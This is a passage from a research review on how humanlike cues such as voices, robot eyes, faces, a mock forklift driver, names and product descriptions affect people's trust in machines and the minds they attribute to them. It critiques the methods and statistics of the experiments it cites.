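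*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for four weeks. Participants spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 5.56 with the neutral one. But the experiment has the same bundling problem, because the instructions that made the voice more expressive also changed what it said. Its main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, dependence and problematic use. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* notes that voice has raised both anthropomorphism and trust in studies that compare speech with text alone. Those comparisons do not isolate expressiveness either.

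What the machine does can also reverse the effect of its voice. In *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues (2024) varied how human a team's voice assistant sounded and how helpful it was. Whether the humanlike voice made the assistant seem more or less humanlike and alive depended on its helpfulness. Schroeder and Epley held the script constant within each comparison, which isolated the effect of voice but meant they could not have found an interaction of this kind.

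Rutsatz (2026) describes a University of Augsburg study of customer service robots that make a mistake and then respond to the customer. Customers found the response more caring and supportive when the robot had a more humanlike voice. This result comes closest to a judgment about the robot's aims, because a caring employee wants the customer to be all right. But customers were describing the response, and someone can find an apology caring without believing that the robot wants anything. Researchers could separate the two judgments by asking customers what they expect the robot to do if a refund would help them but cost the company money.

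## Eyes, faces and a mock driver on robots and vehicles

People can react to a machine's eyes even in a photograph, without hearing it speak. Hietanen, Linnunsalo and Küster (2026) used an image generator to make 48 realistic pictures of full-bodied humanoid robots. Each robot appeared both with eyes and with its eyes digitally removed. Dolan (2026), in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*, reports that some robots had childlike proportions and others adult ones, and that some had a display screen instead of a humanlike face.

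In the first experiment, 200 adults from Western, English-speaking countries each saw 24 pictures and answered four questions about each robot on a scale from 1 to 9. The questions covered agency, such as whether the robot could act with self-control, and experience, such as whether it could feel fear. Heise's article *People are more likely to attribute consciousness to robots with eyes*, which covers an earlier version of the paper, also mentions acting with deliberation, telling right from wrong, and having a personality and consciousness. Deliberation is the closest of these to purpose, though it does not specify an aim.

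Participants rated the robots with eyes higher on both agency and experience, and the difference was larger for the childlike robots. The difference appeared whether the eyes were part of the face or on a screen, according to Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025). Neither account gives the size of the difference.

The pictured robots did nothing, so their behaviour cannot explain the result. But erasing a robot's eyes may make its face look damaged or unfinished, so the comparison does not show whether having eyes raised the ratings or removing them lowered the ratings. Robots designed without eyes, such as ones with a smooth visor, would make a fairer control. Participants may also have assumed that a robot with eyes could see, which would be a reasonable guess when they knew nothing else about it. A robot that can see might well seem better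 able to control itself.

Particular human features may matter more than a general resemblance to a person. *Seeing Minds in Others* reports that people saw no more mind in humanoid robots than in mechanical ones, and that mind ratings rose only when the images included human features. Eyes may be one of those features, since they raised ratings even on machines still recognizable as robots.

### What a timed test can show

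The second experiment used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words into categories. In the usual version, a participant presses one key for robots with eyes and for words such as "planful", and another key for eyeless robots and words such as "mindless". Then the pairings switch. Someone who associates eyes with planning should be faster with the first pairings than the second.

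Hietanen and colleagues gave 51 people words related to agency ("autonomous", "planful", "passive", "mindless") and 49 people words related to experience ("emotional", "sensitive", "impassive", "unfeeling"). Both groups associated eyes with the words that suggest more of a mind. The researchers conclude that eyes increase mind perception at an early, preconscious stage of processing.

The test supports a weaker claim, that people make the association quickly and without being asked for their opinion of a robot. This makes it less likely that the ratings in the first experiment reflected only what participants thought the researchers wanted to hear. But participants could see every picture and word clearly, and they had to decide which key to press. A fast response may also draw on something learned, for instance from years of watching cartoons in which anything with eyes can think. To show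 that the effect is preconscious, the researchers would need a test such as showing pictures too briefly for anyone to notice the eyes.

Another problem is that "autonomous" and "planful" sound more flattering than "passive" and "mindless", so people who simply prefer faces with eyes might produce the same pattern. The test also measures only relative associations. It can show that people associate "planful" more with eyes than with missing eyes, but not that anyone thinks the robot has plans.

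Dolan also reports that the effect on experience words was stronger among people with a keen interest in new technology. The researchers suggest that these people expect modern robots to have some capacity to feel, and that an eyeless face goes against that expectation. If so, part of the effect comes from missing eyes making a robot seem less able to feel. The effect would also depend on what people believe about robots, which is in some tension with the idea that it happens before they have time to think.

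### The same robot with three faces

In *Robots with Display Screens*, Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013) had thirty students and university staff each meet a real, wheeled healthcare robot three times. Each time, the robot came into the room, explained how to put on a blood pressure cuff, announced the results and left. Its screen showed a humanlike face, a silver face with blank holes for eyes, or just the words "healthcare robot", in an order that varied between participants.

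| Rating (range) | No face | Silver face | Humanlike face | Humanlike face compared with no face (approximate d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike (0 to 100) | 21.7 | 39.2 | 49.4 | 1.36 |
| Alive (0 to 100) | 20.5 | 31.3 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Sociable (0 to 6) | 1.50 | 2.17 | 2.57 | 0.65 |
| Amiable (0 to 4) | 1.50 | 1.93 | 2.63 | 0.79 |
| Trustworthy (0 to 3) | 2.70 | 2.63 | 2.57 | −0.20 |
| Eerie (0 to 100) | not asked | 54.5 | 39.7 | |

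Both faces also raised ratings of agency and experience above those for the blank screen, but the two faces did not differ reliably from each other. Based on the published statistics, the choice of display accounted for about 24% of the variation in each person's agency ratings across the three meetings and about 28% of the variation in their experience ratings.

The agency score was the sum of three answers about the robot's capacity to think, recognize emotions and communicate. It left out planning, the item closest to purpose. The faces' lips moved in time with the speech, so the robot may have scored higher on agency partly because it looked better at communicating.

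Each participant also saw all three versions and knew that the researchers wanted to know which one people preferred. Only the display changed, so it must have been fairly obvious what the ratings were meant to measure. People who saw only one version might have given the face less weight.

Trustworthiness did not follow the same pattern as the other ratings. All three versions scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a face to improve on a blank screen, and the blank screen scored slightly higher. One participant found the faceless robot more honest in some ways, because nothing about it suggested a person inside. The score came from three pairs of adjectives, such as "dishonest" and "honest", so it did not measure whether participants would have relied on the robot's readings. Participants' blood pressure was about the same whichever face they saw.

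### The uncanny valley

Broadbent and colleagues included the silver face because of the uncanny valley, a hypothesis the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. According to Mori, people feel more comfortable with robots that look more human, until the resemblance is close but not quite right and the robots start to seem eerie. On a graph of comfort against human likeness, this sudden dip looks like a valley.

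Participants found the silver face eerier than the humanlike one (d of roughly 0.6). An odd face may be a worse design choice than no face, since only three of the 30 participants chose the silver face as their favourite, while nine chose the blank screen and 18 chose the humanlike face.

This is weak evidence for an uncanny valley, though. Participants rated even the "humanlike" face only 49 out of 100 for human likeness, and rated the silver face lower still. If eeriness peaks just short of perfect resemblance, the humanlike face should have been nearer the peak. A simpler explanation is that people disliked the silver face because it had holes where its eyes should have been. *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley* suggests that altered eyes are unsettling in themselves, and gives the example of the monster in *Pan's Labyrinth*, which has eyes in its palms.

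Psychologists have several explanations for the uncanny valley. A humanlike robot may raise expectations that its behaviour disappoints, or its features may give conflicting evidence about whether it is a person or a machine. A third explanation, based on mind perception, is that people find it disturbing when a machine seems able to feel. Broadbent and colleagues describe an experiment by Gray and Wegner in which people who watched a video of a robot's face thought it was more able to feel than people who saw the mechanical back of its head did. This difference helped to explain why they found the robot uncanny.

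In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues gave people written descriptions of new robots instead of showing them faces. Robots that could feel seemed eerier than robots that could plan ahead and control themselves, which seemed eerier than robots without a mind. Describing a robot as able to plan can therefore make it more disturbing, although this does not show what people feared it might be planning.

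Broadbent and colleagues found no significant correlation between eeriness and either agency or experience. But with 30 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a modest one. Among people who saw the same humanlike face, those who found it eerier also rated the robot as less sociable, amiable and trustworthy, with correlations of about −0.5.

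### A humanoid in the driver's seat

Industrial vehicles rarely have a face, so Schreiter, Morillo-Mendez and colleagues (2022) added a mock driver to one in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Trust in an Industrial Human-Robot Interaction*. They seated NAO, the small humanoid from Wallkötter and colleagues' experiment, on top of a driverless forklift as if it were at the wheel. Participants walked towards the forklift along a corridor two metres wide and passed it, doing this three times. The forklift moved at 0.6 metres per second and curved left, curved right or went straight ahead.

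Nineteen people met the forklift with NAO on board and 14 met it without. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire on trust in industrial robots. The average score was 59.7 with the mock driver and 52.5 without, a standardized difference (d) of roughly 0.7.

The result narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold for significance (p = .051). Schreiter and colleagues call it "marginally significant" in the results but a "significant increment" in the abstract. A p-value of .051 is barely different from .049, and the label matters less than how uncertain the estimate is. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 17-point gap in the mock driver's favour to almost no gap.

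Thirteen of the 19 people who met the mock driver were women, compared with five of the 14 who met the forklift alone, and Schreiter and colleagues do not describe assigning participants at random. If women and men trusted the vehicle differently for reasons unrelated to the mock driver, that could produce part of the gap in trust between the groups.

The scoring adds to the uncertainty. Schreiter and colleagues dropped several questions about a robot's gripper from the original questionnaire, because the forklift didn't have one, and gave extra weight to the questions that remained. One answer about reliability, given on a scale from 1 to 7, therefore counts four times in a total that can reach 70. A one-point difference on that answer moves the total by four points, more than half the gap between the groups.

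The mock driver also gave participants real information. When someone came within about two metres, NAO turned its head to follow them until they had passed. The movement depended on a camera that detected people, so it showed participants that the system had detected them. They may have trusted the forklift more because it appeared to have noticed them, rather than because a humanoid was sitting on it. Testing a version with a fixed head would have separated these two explanations.

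But the forklift kept to one of its three routes at a constant speed, regardless of whom NAO looked at. Anyone who took NAO's gaze to mean that the vehicle would make room for them was wrong. Schreiter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of raising trust through appearance alone, giving the example of a vehicle that fails to brake for a person in its way. Their questionnaire covered trust in the robot, but they did not ask participants what they thought the forklift or its driver was trying to do.

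### Faces on industrial robots

Other industrial experiments give little reason to expect a face to increase trust. Schreiter and colleagues contrast their result with one from Onnasch and Hildebrandt (2021), who put a face on a screen attached to a robot arm and found no increase in trust. They also cite an experiment in which researchers gave a robot arm sunglasses, breathing-like movements and a gaze. People found it more sociable and likeable but trusted it no more than before.

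Schreiter and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the difference. In the earlier experiments, the robot had to hand over or manipulate objects, and participants could not assume it would succeed. Walking past a slow forklift depends much less on the machine's performance, so appearance may have had more influence. This explanation is plausible, but the forklift result is the least certain of the three and may be due to chance.

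In *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust*, Roesler and Onnasch compared a humanlike and a technical design for an industrial robot that developed a fault. Participants thought the humanlike one was less reliable, which surprised the researchers. In *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots*, 65 people assembled products with a virtual robot. Their trust grew as they worked with it, whether it looked humanlike or mechanical, and trust did not differ significantly between the two designs.

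In *The Robot Eyes Don't Have It*, Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues found that robot eyes brought marginally higher trust but lower performance, which also matters in a factory. *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI* (Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt, 2023) offers a possible reason. People tend to follow a gaze whether or not it points to anything, so eyes that move independently of the robot's actions can distract them from their work.

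### Eyes that show where a machine is going

Whether eyes are informative depends on how they relate to the machine's movements as well as on what they look like. Kawabe, Akiyama and Yokosaka (2025), in *The influence of eye position on the animacy impression*, put eyes on top of a small cube-shaped robot and asked people whether it seemed like a live animal, moved under its own power and had intentions. Ratings were higher when the eyes were on the side the cube was moving towards than when they were at the back or to one side.

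This is one of the few experiments in which researchers asked directly about intention, though participants rated only whether the cube had intentions, not what they were. The cube followed a path that a computer had generated from smoothly varying random numbers, so it had no destination. The eyes on its front correctly showed which way it was moving at that moment, but they also made it seem to have an intention that its path did not reflect. A cue can therefore help people predict a movement and still mislead them about the reason for it.

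Pedestrians need to know what an approaching car is about to do, but with no driver to make eye contact with, it is hard to tell whether a self-driving car has detected them. In *Eyes on a car*, a 2017 experiment, Chang, Toda and colleagues proposed eye-like headlights that turn toward a pedestrian when the car is going to stop for them. In virtual reality, the eyes reduced the average time people took to decide whether to cross, from 2.32 to 2.03 seconds, an effect size (d) of about 0.3.

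The same group later fitted a golf cart with two large motorized eyes. The University of Tokyo's *Can eyes on self-driving cars reduce accidents?* (2022) describes how the researchers covered the windscreen to hide the driver and used a 360-degree camera to film the cart approaching. Eighteen people then watched the scenes in virtual reality, 40 times each. They had to imagine they were in a hurry and decide within three seconds whether to cross in front of the cart.

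When the cart had eyes, they looked at the pedestrian if the cart was going to stop and away if it was not. Without eyes, it gave participants no comparable cue. Men made many dangerous crossings, walking out when the cart was not going to stop, while women more often waited when it was. The eyes reduced the men's dangerous crossings and the women's unnecessary waiting. The study had only nine men and nine women, and the researchers had not expected a difference between them, so the gender result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

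These decisions come closer to measuring purpose attribution than most of the ratings do, because participants had to work out which of two things the cart was going to do, and each answer was right or wrong. But the experiment does not show that eyes convey this information particularly well. The eyeless cart gave participants less information, so a lamp that lit up whenever the cart was about to stop might have helped just as much. Participants also didn't need to think that the cart had a mind, and both those who found the eyes cute and those who found them creepy could read them.

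It is less clear whether people would understand the eyes without help. In *A Field Study on Pedestrians' Thoughts toward a Car with Gazing Eyes*, Gui, Toda and colleagues (2023) mounted a pair of eyes on a real car and drove it around a public space without telling pedestrians anything in advance. Their questionnaire is a good way to find out how people interpret the eyes, but it cannot show whether people would cross more safely.

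ScienceAlert quotes the researchers' reasoning that if a car's eyes aren't looking at a pedestrian, the car has not recognized them and they should not cross. It is riskier to infer that crossing is safe because the eyes are looking. In the experiment, every cart that had detected the pedestrian was also going to stop, but a real car may detect someone and keep going because it has right of way. The eyes, like the mock driver on the forklift, can show pedestrians that a vehicle has detected them without showing what it will do next. If two people are standing side by side at the kerb, both may think that the car is looking at them.

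### When the eyes point the wrong way

A researcher moved the golf cart's eyes by hand to match what the cart was going to do, so they never misled anyone. Eyes controlled by software would sometimes be wrong. The best evidence about what happens when eyes are wrong comes from experiments with screens and robot arms.

Onnasch and colleagues showed 39 people arrows, photographed human eyes or one of two simple drawings of robot eyes, pointing or looking towards one of eight places on a screen. Participants then had to identify a letter as quickly as possible. In about a fifth of the trials, the letter appeared in a different place. Misleading arrows slowed responses by an average of 130 milliseconds, and misleading cues from one of the drawn designs slowed them by 119. Participants responded fastest overall with the drawn eyes, ahead of the photographed ones, perhaps because the drawings'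 strong contrasts made them easier to read. A picture of a robot with drawn eyes also got higher ratings for competence.

*Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025) reports a later experiment with a real robot arm. The arm reached for one of six coloured squares while a screen above it showed eyes, arrows or nothing, and 42 participants had to pick the square they thought it was heading for. The researchers did not tell them that the eyes and arrows showed where the arm would go. People who saw the eyes looked at the right square sooner than people who saw a blank screen, but they did not choose it any faster. Of the 28 participants who saw eyes or arrows, 20 said they had used them only sometimes or never.

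The eyes and arrows twice pointed to the wrong square, and only nine people noticed. Neither cue changed trust or mind ratings. Most of these people didn't treat the cues as signals, so the cues had little effect on them whether they were right or wrong.

Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026), in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, then explained the cues in advance, made their direction easier to see and ran the experiment twice, with 42 new participants each time. This time, while the eyes were reliable, people who saw them chose the right square faster than people with a blank screen, by as much as 893 milliseconds in the first study and 722 in the second. Across both studies, the advantage over a blank screen converts to a d of roughly 0.95 for the eyes and 0.5 for the arrows. The arrows conveyed the same information, so the eyes' advantage of about 0.45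 over them suggests that something about eyes made it quicker to use.

In Schroeder's terms, the eyes made the robot's next move easier to predict without making the robot seem more mindful. Agency scores did not differ reliably between eyes, arrows and a blank screen in either study, although one of the two agency questions asked whether the robot could plan actions. Almost everyone gave the robot the lowest possible score for experience. By contrast, eyes had raised mind ratings for the pictured humanoids, even though they conveyed nothing about what those robots would do.

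The comparison has limits. Each group had only 14 people, so the studies could have missed a moderate effect on mind ratings. Participants also gave those ratings at the end, after they had seen the cues fail. People who have watched an industrial arm reach for coloured squares for several minutes need to guess less about its capacities than people who see a humanoid in a picture. The aim participants had to judge, where the arm was heading, was also very simple, and they did not have to consider why the arm wanted the yellow square or whether it wanted anything.

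Halfway through the second of three blocks, the cues pointed to the wrong square twice, although the arm itself made no mistake. This time most participants noticed, and their trust fell sharply. The table below gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, with the original study's figure first in each cell and the repetition's second.

| Cue | After the first block, with no errors | After the block with two wrong cues | After a final block with no errors |
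|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3.75 / 3.82 | 2.36 / 2.54 | 3.39 / 3.36 |
| Arrows | 4.14 / 3.96 | 3.18 / 3.14 | 3.93 / 3.93 |
| None | 3.75 / 3.64 | 3.89 / 3.79 | 3.96 / 3.64 |

Trust fell somewhat further with the eyes than with the arrows in both studies, although with groups this small that could be chance. Even before the errors, people did not trust the eyes more than the other displays. The eyes' only benefit was speed, and that advantage over a blank screen disappeared for the rest of the block after the two wrong cues. Participants spent longer watching the arm, apparently waiting for it to confirm what the eyes had indicated. Speed and trust largely recovered once the cues were reliable again.

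A pedestrian may not get that chance. People in the laboratory could wait to see where the arm went, and a wrong guess only delayed them slightly. On a road, pedestrians can take the equivalent precaution by watching whether the car slows down, as they would if it had no eyes. But the more reliable the eyes have been, the less reason anyone has to check. If the eyes wrongly turn away, a pedestrian loses a few seconds at the kerb, but if they wrongly settle on someone, that person could step out in front of a car that isn't going to stop.

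## Names, backstories and descriptions given in advance

People usually get a description of a machine once, before they deal with it, whereas they can see its eyes or hear its voice throughout. They then have to combine the description with what they see the machine do. A description may therefore change someone's opinion of a robot only until the robot starts working.

### The same descriptions online and in person

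Wallkötter and colleagues tested the same two descriptions of NAO in both settings. Online, the description suggesting a richer mind raised mind ratings (d = 0.76). Those participants saw NAO's picture, the description and the questionnaire on a single page, so they could look back at the description while they answered, and some may have just repeated it.

The live experiment had 99 usable participants, all recruited at Uppsala University. Each student read one of the descriptions on a laptop and then played the Tower of Hanoi with NAO. Players of this puzzle move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. NAO and the student took turns, but the student moved the disks for both because NAO couldn't pick them up. The researchers also varied NAO's behaviour. The more social version waved, nodded, looked at the student and said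 "we", while the less social version only pointed and kept its eyes on the game. After the game, the students rated NAO's mind on a scale from 1 to 5.

| NAO's behaviour | Description suggesting a poorer mind | Description suggesting a richer mind | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less social | 2.15 | 2.48 | 0.43 |
| More social | 2.47 | 2.54 | 0.09 |
| Both combined | 2.31 | 2.50 | 0.24 |

The descriptions had no significant effect on ratings of NAO's mind, on how humanlike it seemed or on moral concern for it. Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that a live robot gives people many sources of evidence about its mind, so each source counts for less. A picture with a paragraph of text gives them little other evidence.

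This explanation is plausible, but the researchers devised it after seeing the results, and part of their data fits it poorly. If the students had relied on what they saw NAO do instead of the description, its behaviour should have made more difference than the description. But the two made the same difference, from 2.31 to 2.50, and neither was significant.

The samples also differed. The online participants were paid survey workers in English-speaking countries. Wallkötter and colleagues argue that age, gender and technical background can't explain the discrepancy, because none of them correlated with the students' mind ratings. But nearly all the students were in their twenties, so their ratings are weak evidence about the effect of age. The students also answered after a whole game, without the text in front of them, and might have forgotten much of it even if they had spent the time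 playing against each other.

The effect may not have been smaller in person. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about −0.15 to 0.64 for the live experiment and from about 0.3 to 1.2 for the online one. When the researchers compared the experiments directly, they found no significant difference between the effects (p = .069). With 99 people, a simple comparison of two groups would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the online one, but it would have detected a d of 0.24 only about one time in five. Wallkötter and colleagues recommend a follow-up with more than 200 people, but researchers would need about 550 for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24.

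### A backstory for a toy robot

People can also respond to a description when the robot is right in front of them. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, and then hit it with a mallet. The toy moved while some people watched and stayed still for others. The researchers timed how long each person hesitated before striking, and counted a refusal as one second longer than the longest hesitation.

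Before the experimenters brought out the mallet, a third of the participants read that the toy was called Frank, was friendly and easily distracted, liked to play and sometimes escaped. Another third read that "this object" had been moving around the lab for months, had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly since. The rest read no description.

People hesitated for an average of 3.5 seconds without a story, 5.4 seconds after reading about Frank and 6.1 seconds after reading about the nameless object. A story therefore didn't need a name or a personality to have an effect. But both differences from the no-story group only just reached significance, and only because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The participants without a story had nothing to read, and any text might slow people down a little, so a page of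 technical specifications would have been a better comparison.

The stories made much more difference when the toy had stayed still. Average hesitation rose from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds for the still toy, but only from 4.4 to 5.1 seconds for the moving one. The increase for the still toy remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Darling and colleagues suggest that some people may have disliked the insect-like movement, or that the movement may have been too simple to match the story. The second reason resembles Wallkötter and colleagues' explanation, since both hold that people give a description less weight when they have seen what the robot does.

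Hesitation is poor evidence that people thought the toy wanted anything. In Gray and colleagues' survey, reluctance to harm a character correlated mainly with its perceived capacity to feel. The results here are consistent with this. People who scored high on empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion, hesitated for 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds for the rest. Among those who saw the still toy, empathic concern correlated with longer hesitation if they had read a story (0.37) but not if they had read nothing (−0.12).

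Darling and colleagues conclude that the stories led people to empathize with the robot. The stories may instead have made the toy sound like the laboratory's pet, so that considerate people hesitated to smash something its owners seemed fond of. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought Frank wanted, although participants had read that he liked to play.

### Descriptions followed by a shared task

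A humanlike description can also make people less generous towards a robot. In Onnasch and Roesler's *Anthropomorphizing Robots* (2019), people read either a humanlike or a functional description of the robot NAO before working with it on a task. They could then donate money to save it from malfunctioning. In the first of two experiments, people who had read the humanlike description were less willing to donate than those who had read the functional one. In the second, the researchers also explained NAO's practical value for the task, and this disadvantage disappeared.

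The humanlike description may have distracted people from the practical reason for a repair. The description did not make NAO seem more humanlike in either experiment, so the lower donations are not evidence that people saw more of a mind in it. Kindness to a robot may therefore be a poor measure of perceived mind.

*Feeling with a robot*, a later study, tried less dramatic requests than hitting or rescuing a robot. Its 180 participants followed a video of a robot demonstrating the 63 moves needed to solve a six-disk Tower of Hanoi. Half saw Pepper, a humanoid, and half saw Panda, an industrial arm. The researchers had described the robot either as Charlie, with a personal history, or by its technical features, such as its cameras. At the end, participants could write the robot a thank-you note in a guestbook, sign a petition to get it a new sensor, or leave.

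Of the 90 people who had read about Charlie, 57 wrote a note or signed the petition, compared with 54 of the 90 who had read the technical description. Which description people read also had no significant effect on how likeable or competent they found the robot, or on whether they saw it as a tool or a team member. Those who had read about Charlie scored slightly higher on an empathy questionnaire (2.06 against 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 4), but this difference was also not significant (p = .071). Its effect size (d of roughly 0.27) is close to the 0.24 in Wallkötter and colleagues' live experiment. The two questionnaires measured different things, so the match may be a coincidence, and neither experiment was large enough to detect an effect of that size reliably.

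This experiment took place entirely online, so physical presence alone can't easily explain the results. But like Wallkötter and colleagues' students, the participants spent a long time on a task with the robot between reading the description and answering questions about the robot. Where descriptions worked better, people often judged the robot right after reading them. *Feeling with a robot* cites a 2019 experiment by Nijssen and colleagues in which people considering moral dilemmas were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save a group of people if the researchers had described it in a humanlike way.

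A humanlike description does not always change how people judge a robot, even when they judge it immediately. *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (2023) reports an experiment in which 51 people solved puzzles with a real Panda robot arm. Their instructions introduced it either as a colleague called Paul, with humanlike characteristics, or as a tool with the model name PR-5. The two groups trusted the robot about equally, both before it had moved and after they had worked with it. People who had read about Paul also did not rate it as more humanlike. The researcher recruited fewer people than planned, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

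Paul seemed easier to understand than PR-5. On a four-point scale of transparency, which included a statement that how the system works is clear, Paul scored 3.02 and PR-5 scored 2.59 (d ≈ 0.75), although the robot was equally transparent in both cases. The three-factor theory would predict this difference in ratings, since a humanlike introduction encourages people to fill gaps in their understanding of the robot with what they know about people. But the technical specifications may have made PR-5 sound complicated, in which case the name and personality added nothing.

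At least one live experiment has found more of an effect. *Social agent or machine* reports that when people interacted with a social robot for ten minutes, and only the experimenter's introduction varied, the introduction affected how they interacted with the robot and how expressive they were. The social-habit account can explain this change in social behaviour without any change in what people believed about the robot.

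### Descriptions and aims

The experiment with Paul included one of the few measures of anything like purpose, a "purpose" scale in its trust questionnaire meant to capture a machine's motives, benevolence and intentions. Introducing the robot as Paul or PR-5 made no significant difference to this score, but the kind of mistake the robot made did. The score was 3.38 when the robot chose a wrong position for a disk and 3.05 when it also broke the puzzle's basic rule by suggesting a larger disk go on a smaller one. This suggests people judged the robot's intentions more by what it did than by how it was introduced. The result could be due to chance, since the researcher ran a dozen tests across the four scales. The scale also measures how favourably people see a machine's purpose, and someone could give a high score without knowing what that purpose is.

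In a more direct test, cited by Kory Westlund (2016), Stenzel and colleagues told some people that a humanoid robot was an active, intelligent agent and others that it was a mechatronic device merely following commands. People given the first description attributed more intentionality to the robot. But that description came close to telling them that the robot had intentions, and they had good reason to believe a researcher. The result shows that they did, and their judgment would be a mistake only if the description was false.

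The same problem affects what people say about a robot in their own words. The researchers told one group that Charlie played board games with his friends and that the sensor would help him recognize the pieces. One participant in this group then signed the petition "[s]o that Charlie can have even more fun in the future". The remark sounds like purpose attribution, but it may reflect what the group had been told.

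In *Feeling with a robot*, Westlund and colleagues (2016) introduced a robot to children as either a friend or a machine, then interrupted their game and asked them to put the robot away in a box. The introduction did not have the predicted effects on the children's behaviour, but several children explained that the robot was tired or that the box was its home. These explanations imply that the robot wanted to rest or go home, and a rating scale would not have recorded them.

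### Humanlike wording in product descriptions

Most people first hear about an AI product from an advertisement or a news report. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether describing a product in human terms makes people trust it more. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two shopping assistants or two drone systems, and wrote a humanlike and a plain description of each product, both under 80 words. For each pair, the 954 participants read the humanlike description of one product and the plain description of the other, then chose between the products.

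The humanlike wording was of four kinds:

- thinking, with verbs such as "know" and "believe"
- agency, with verbs such as "monitor" and "choose"
- biological metaphors, such as "neurons"
- communication, with verbs such as "ask" and "tell"

In the first study, 333 people said which product they would trust for their own use and which would give its users better output. In the second, 307 people answered only the question about their own use and 314 only the one about output. Inie and colleagues also moved each kind of wording to different products, to separate its effect from that of the product.

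The wording made almost no difference. People chose the product with the humanlike description 51.0% of the time when thinking about their own use and 50.9% of the time when thinking about users in general. Each figure is based on nearly 5,000 choices, so the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, or slightly more because each person made several choices. Unlike the small robot experiments, this one can rule out a large average effect.

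Preferences can differ between products even when the average is near 50%. In the first study, 74% of people preferred the recommender system re-Commender to its rival when re-Commender had the humanlike description, compared with 58% when the rival had it. Personal assistants also did better with humanlike wording. The descriptions of both types of product used verbs of thinking, which suggested that such verbs build trust. But in the second study, people choosing products for their own use picked those described with verbs of thinking only 49.8% of the time. Recommender systems and personal assistants still did somewhat better with a different kind of humanlike wording, so the type of product seems to have mattered more than the choice of verbs.

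One apparent exception is probably an error of interpretation. Inie and colleagues report that people trusted Judy, a legal product, more when it was described in plain wording, but trusted its competitor JurisDecide more when it was described in humanlike wording. By chance, 177 people in the first study saw the humanlike description of JurisDecide and only 138 saw the plain one. Of those who saw each version, 50% chose JurisDecide with the humanlike description and 57% chose it with the plain one, so both legal products did slightly worse with humanlike wording.

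Inie and colleagues also compared people by gender, age, socio-economic status, education and knowledge of computers. Only age was related to their preferences, and only when they were choosing for themselves (p = .048). People aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred humanlike wording, while those aged 66 and over strongly preferred plain wording. No obvious theory predicts this reversal, and the groups had only 26 and 37 people. Testing five characteristics on two questions also gave about a 40% chance of at least one significant result by luck.

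Inie and colleagues replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching" in one plain description and "neural networks" with "weighted networks" in another. Participants' comments show that some people concluded the plainly described product was not AI at all, and a few trusted it more for that reason. Humanlike wording might therefore have increased trust among some participants while the mention of AI reduced it among others. The forced choice also does not show how much people trusted either product, and several chose what they saw as the lesser of two evils.

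The agency wording is the most relevant to purpose, because a system that "chooses" sounds as if it has a goal. Inie and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought the products were trying to do, so the experiment can't show whether the verbs made the products seem purposeful.

### Changing only the name

In most of these experiments, a name came with a personality or a history, as Iris's came with a voice. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) comes closest to testing a name alone. In that study, 1,256 people asked a chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot was called "David" or "bot#156", had a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, and wrote in a conversational or machinelike style. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the eight combinations, so they could estimate the name's effect separately from those of the other two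 cues.

The name had no detectable effect on how humanlike the chatbot seemed. David scored 3.86 on a seven-point scale and bot#156 scored 3.85 (d = 0.005), and the sample was large enough to rule out an average effect of much more than 0.1 in either direction. The conversational style had a small effect (d = 0.18). Reani and colleagues also found no significant effect of the cues on trust. Everyone knew they were dealing with a chatbot and had a whole conversation to judge it by, so a name at the top of the screen may have made little difference to their judgment. A name might matter more to someone who knows nothing else about the machine.

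Who chooses the name may also matter. *Anthropomorphism and the influence of naming of objects*, by Schorn, Horchler and Oberhofer, reports an online experiment comparing objects that had no name, a brand name, a personal name chosen in advance or a personal name chosen by the participant. The self-chosen name led to higher anthropomorphism scores than at least one of the alternatives. But the scores were partly based on whether people would buy or repair the object, which may reflect attachment more than a belief that the object has a mind. Stoner (2018) argues that putting effort and ideas into naming a product makes it feel like one's own. If so, someone who names a robot vacuum cleaner "Mr. Dusty" may want to repair it because it feels like theirs, and a name chosen by the manufacturer would not have the same effect.

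No experiment appears to have changed only the name of a robot or vehicle and then asked people what it was trying to do. "David" would be a poor name for such a test because it doesn't hint at an aim. One of Inie and colleagues' fictional drone systems was called AquaSentinel, which suggests that it is guarding something. To test whether a name can change the aim people see, researchers could give the same drone that name for one group and a neutral name for another, then ask both groups why it was circling a harbour.

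## The same act by a humanlike and a machinelike robot

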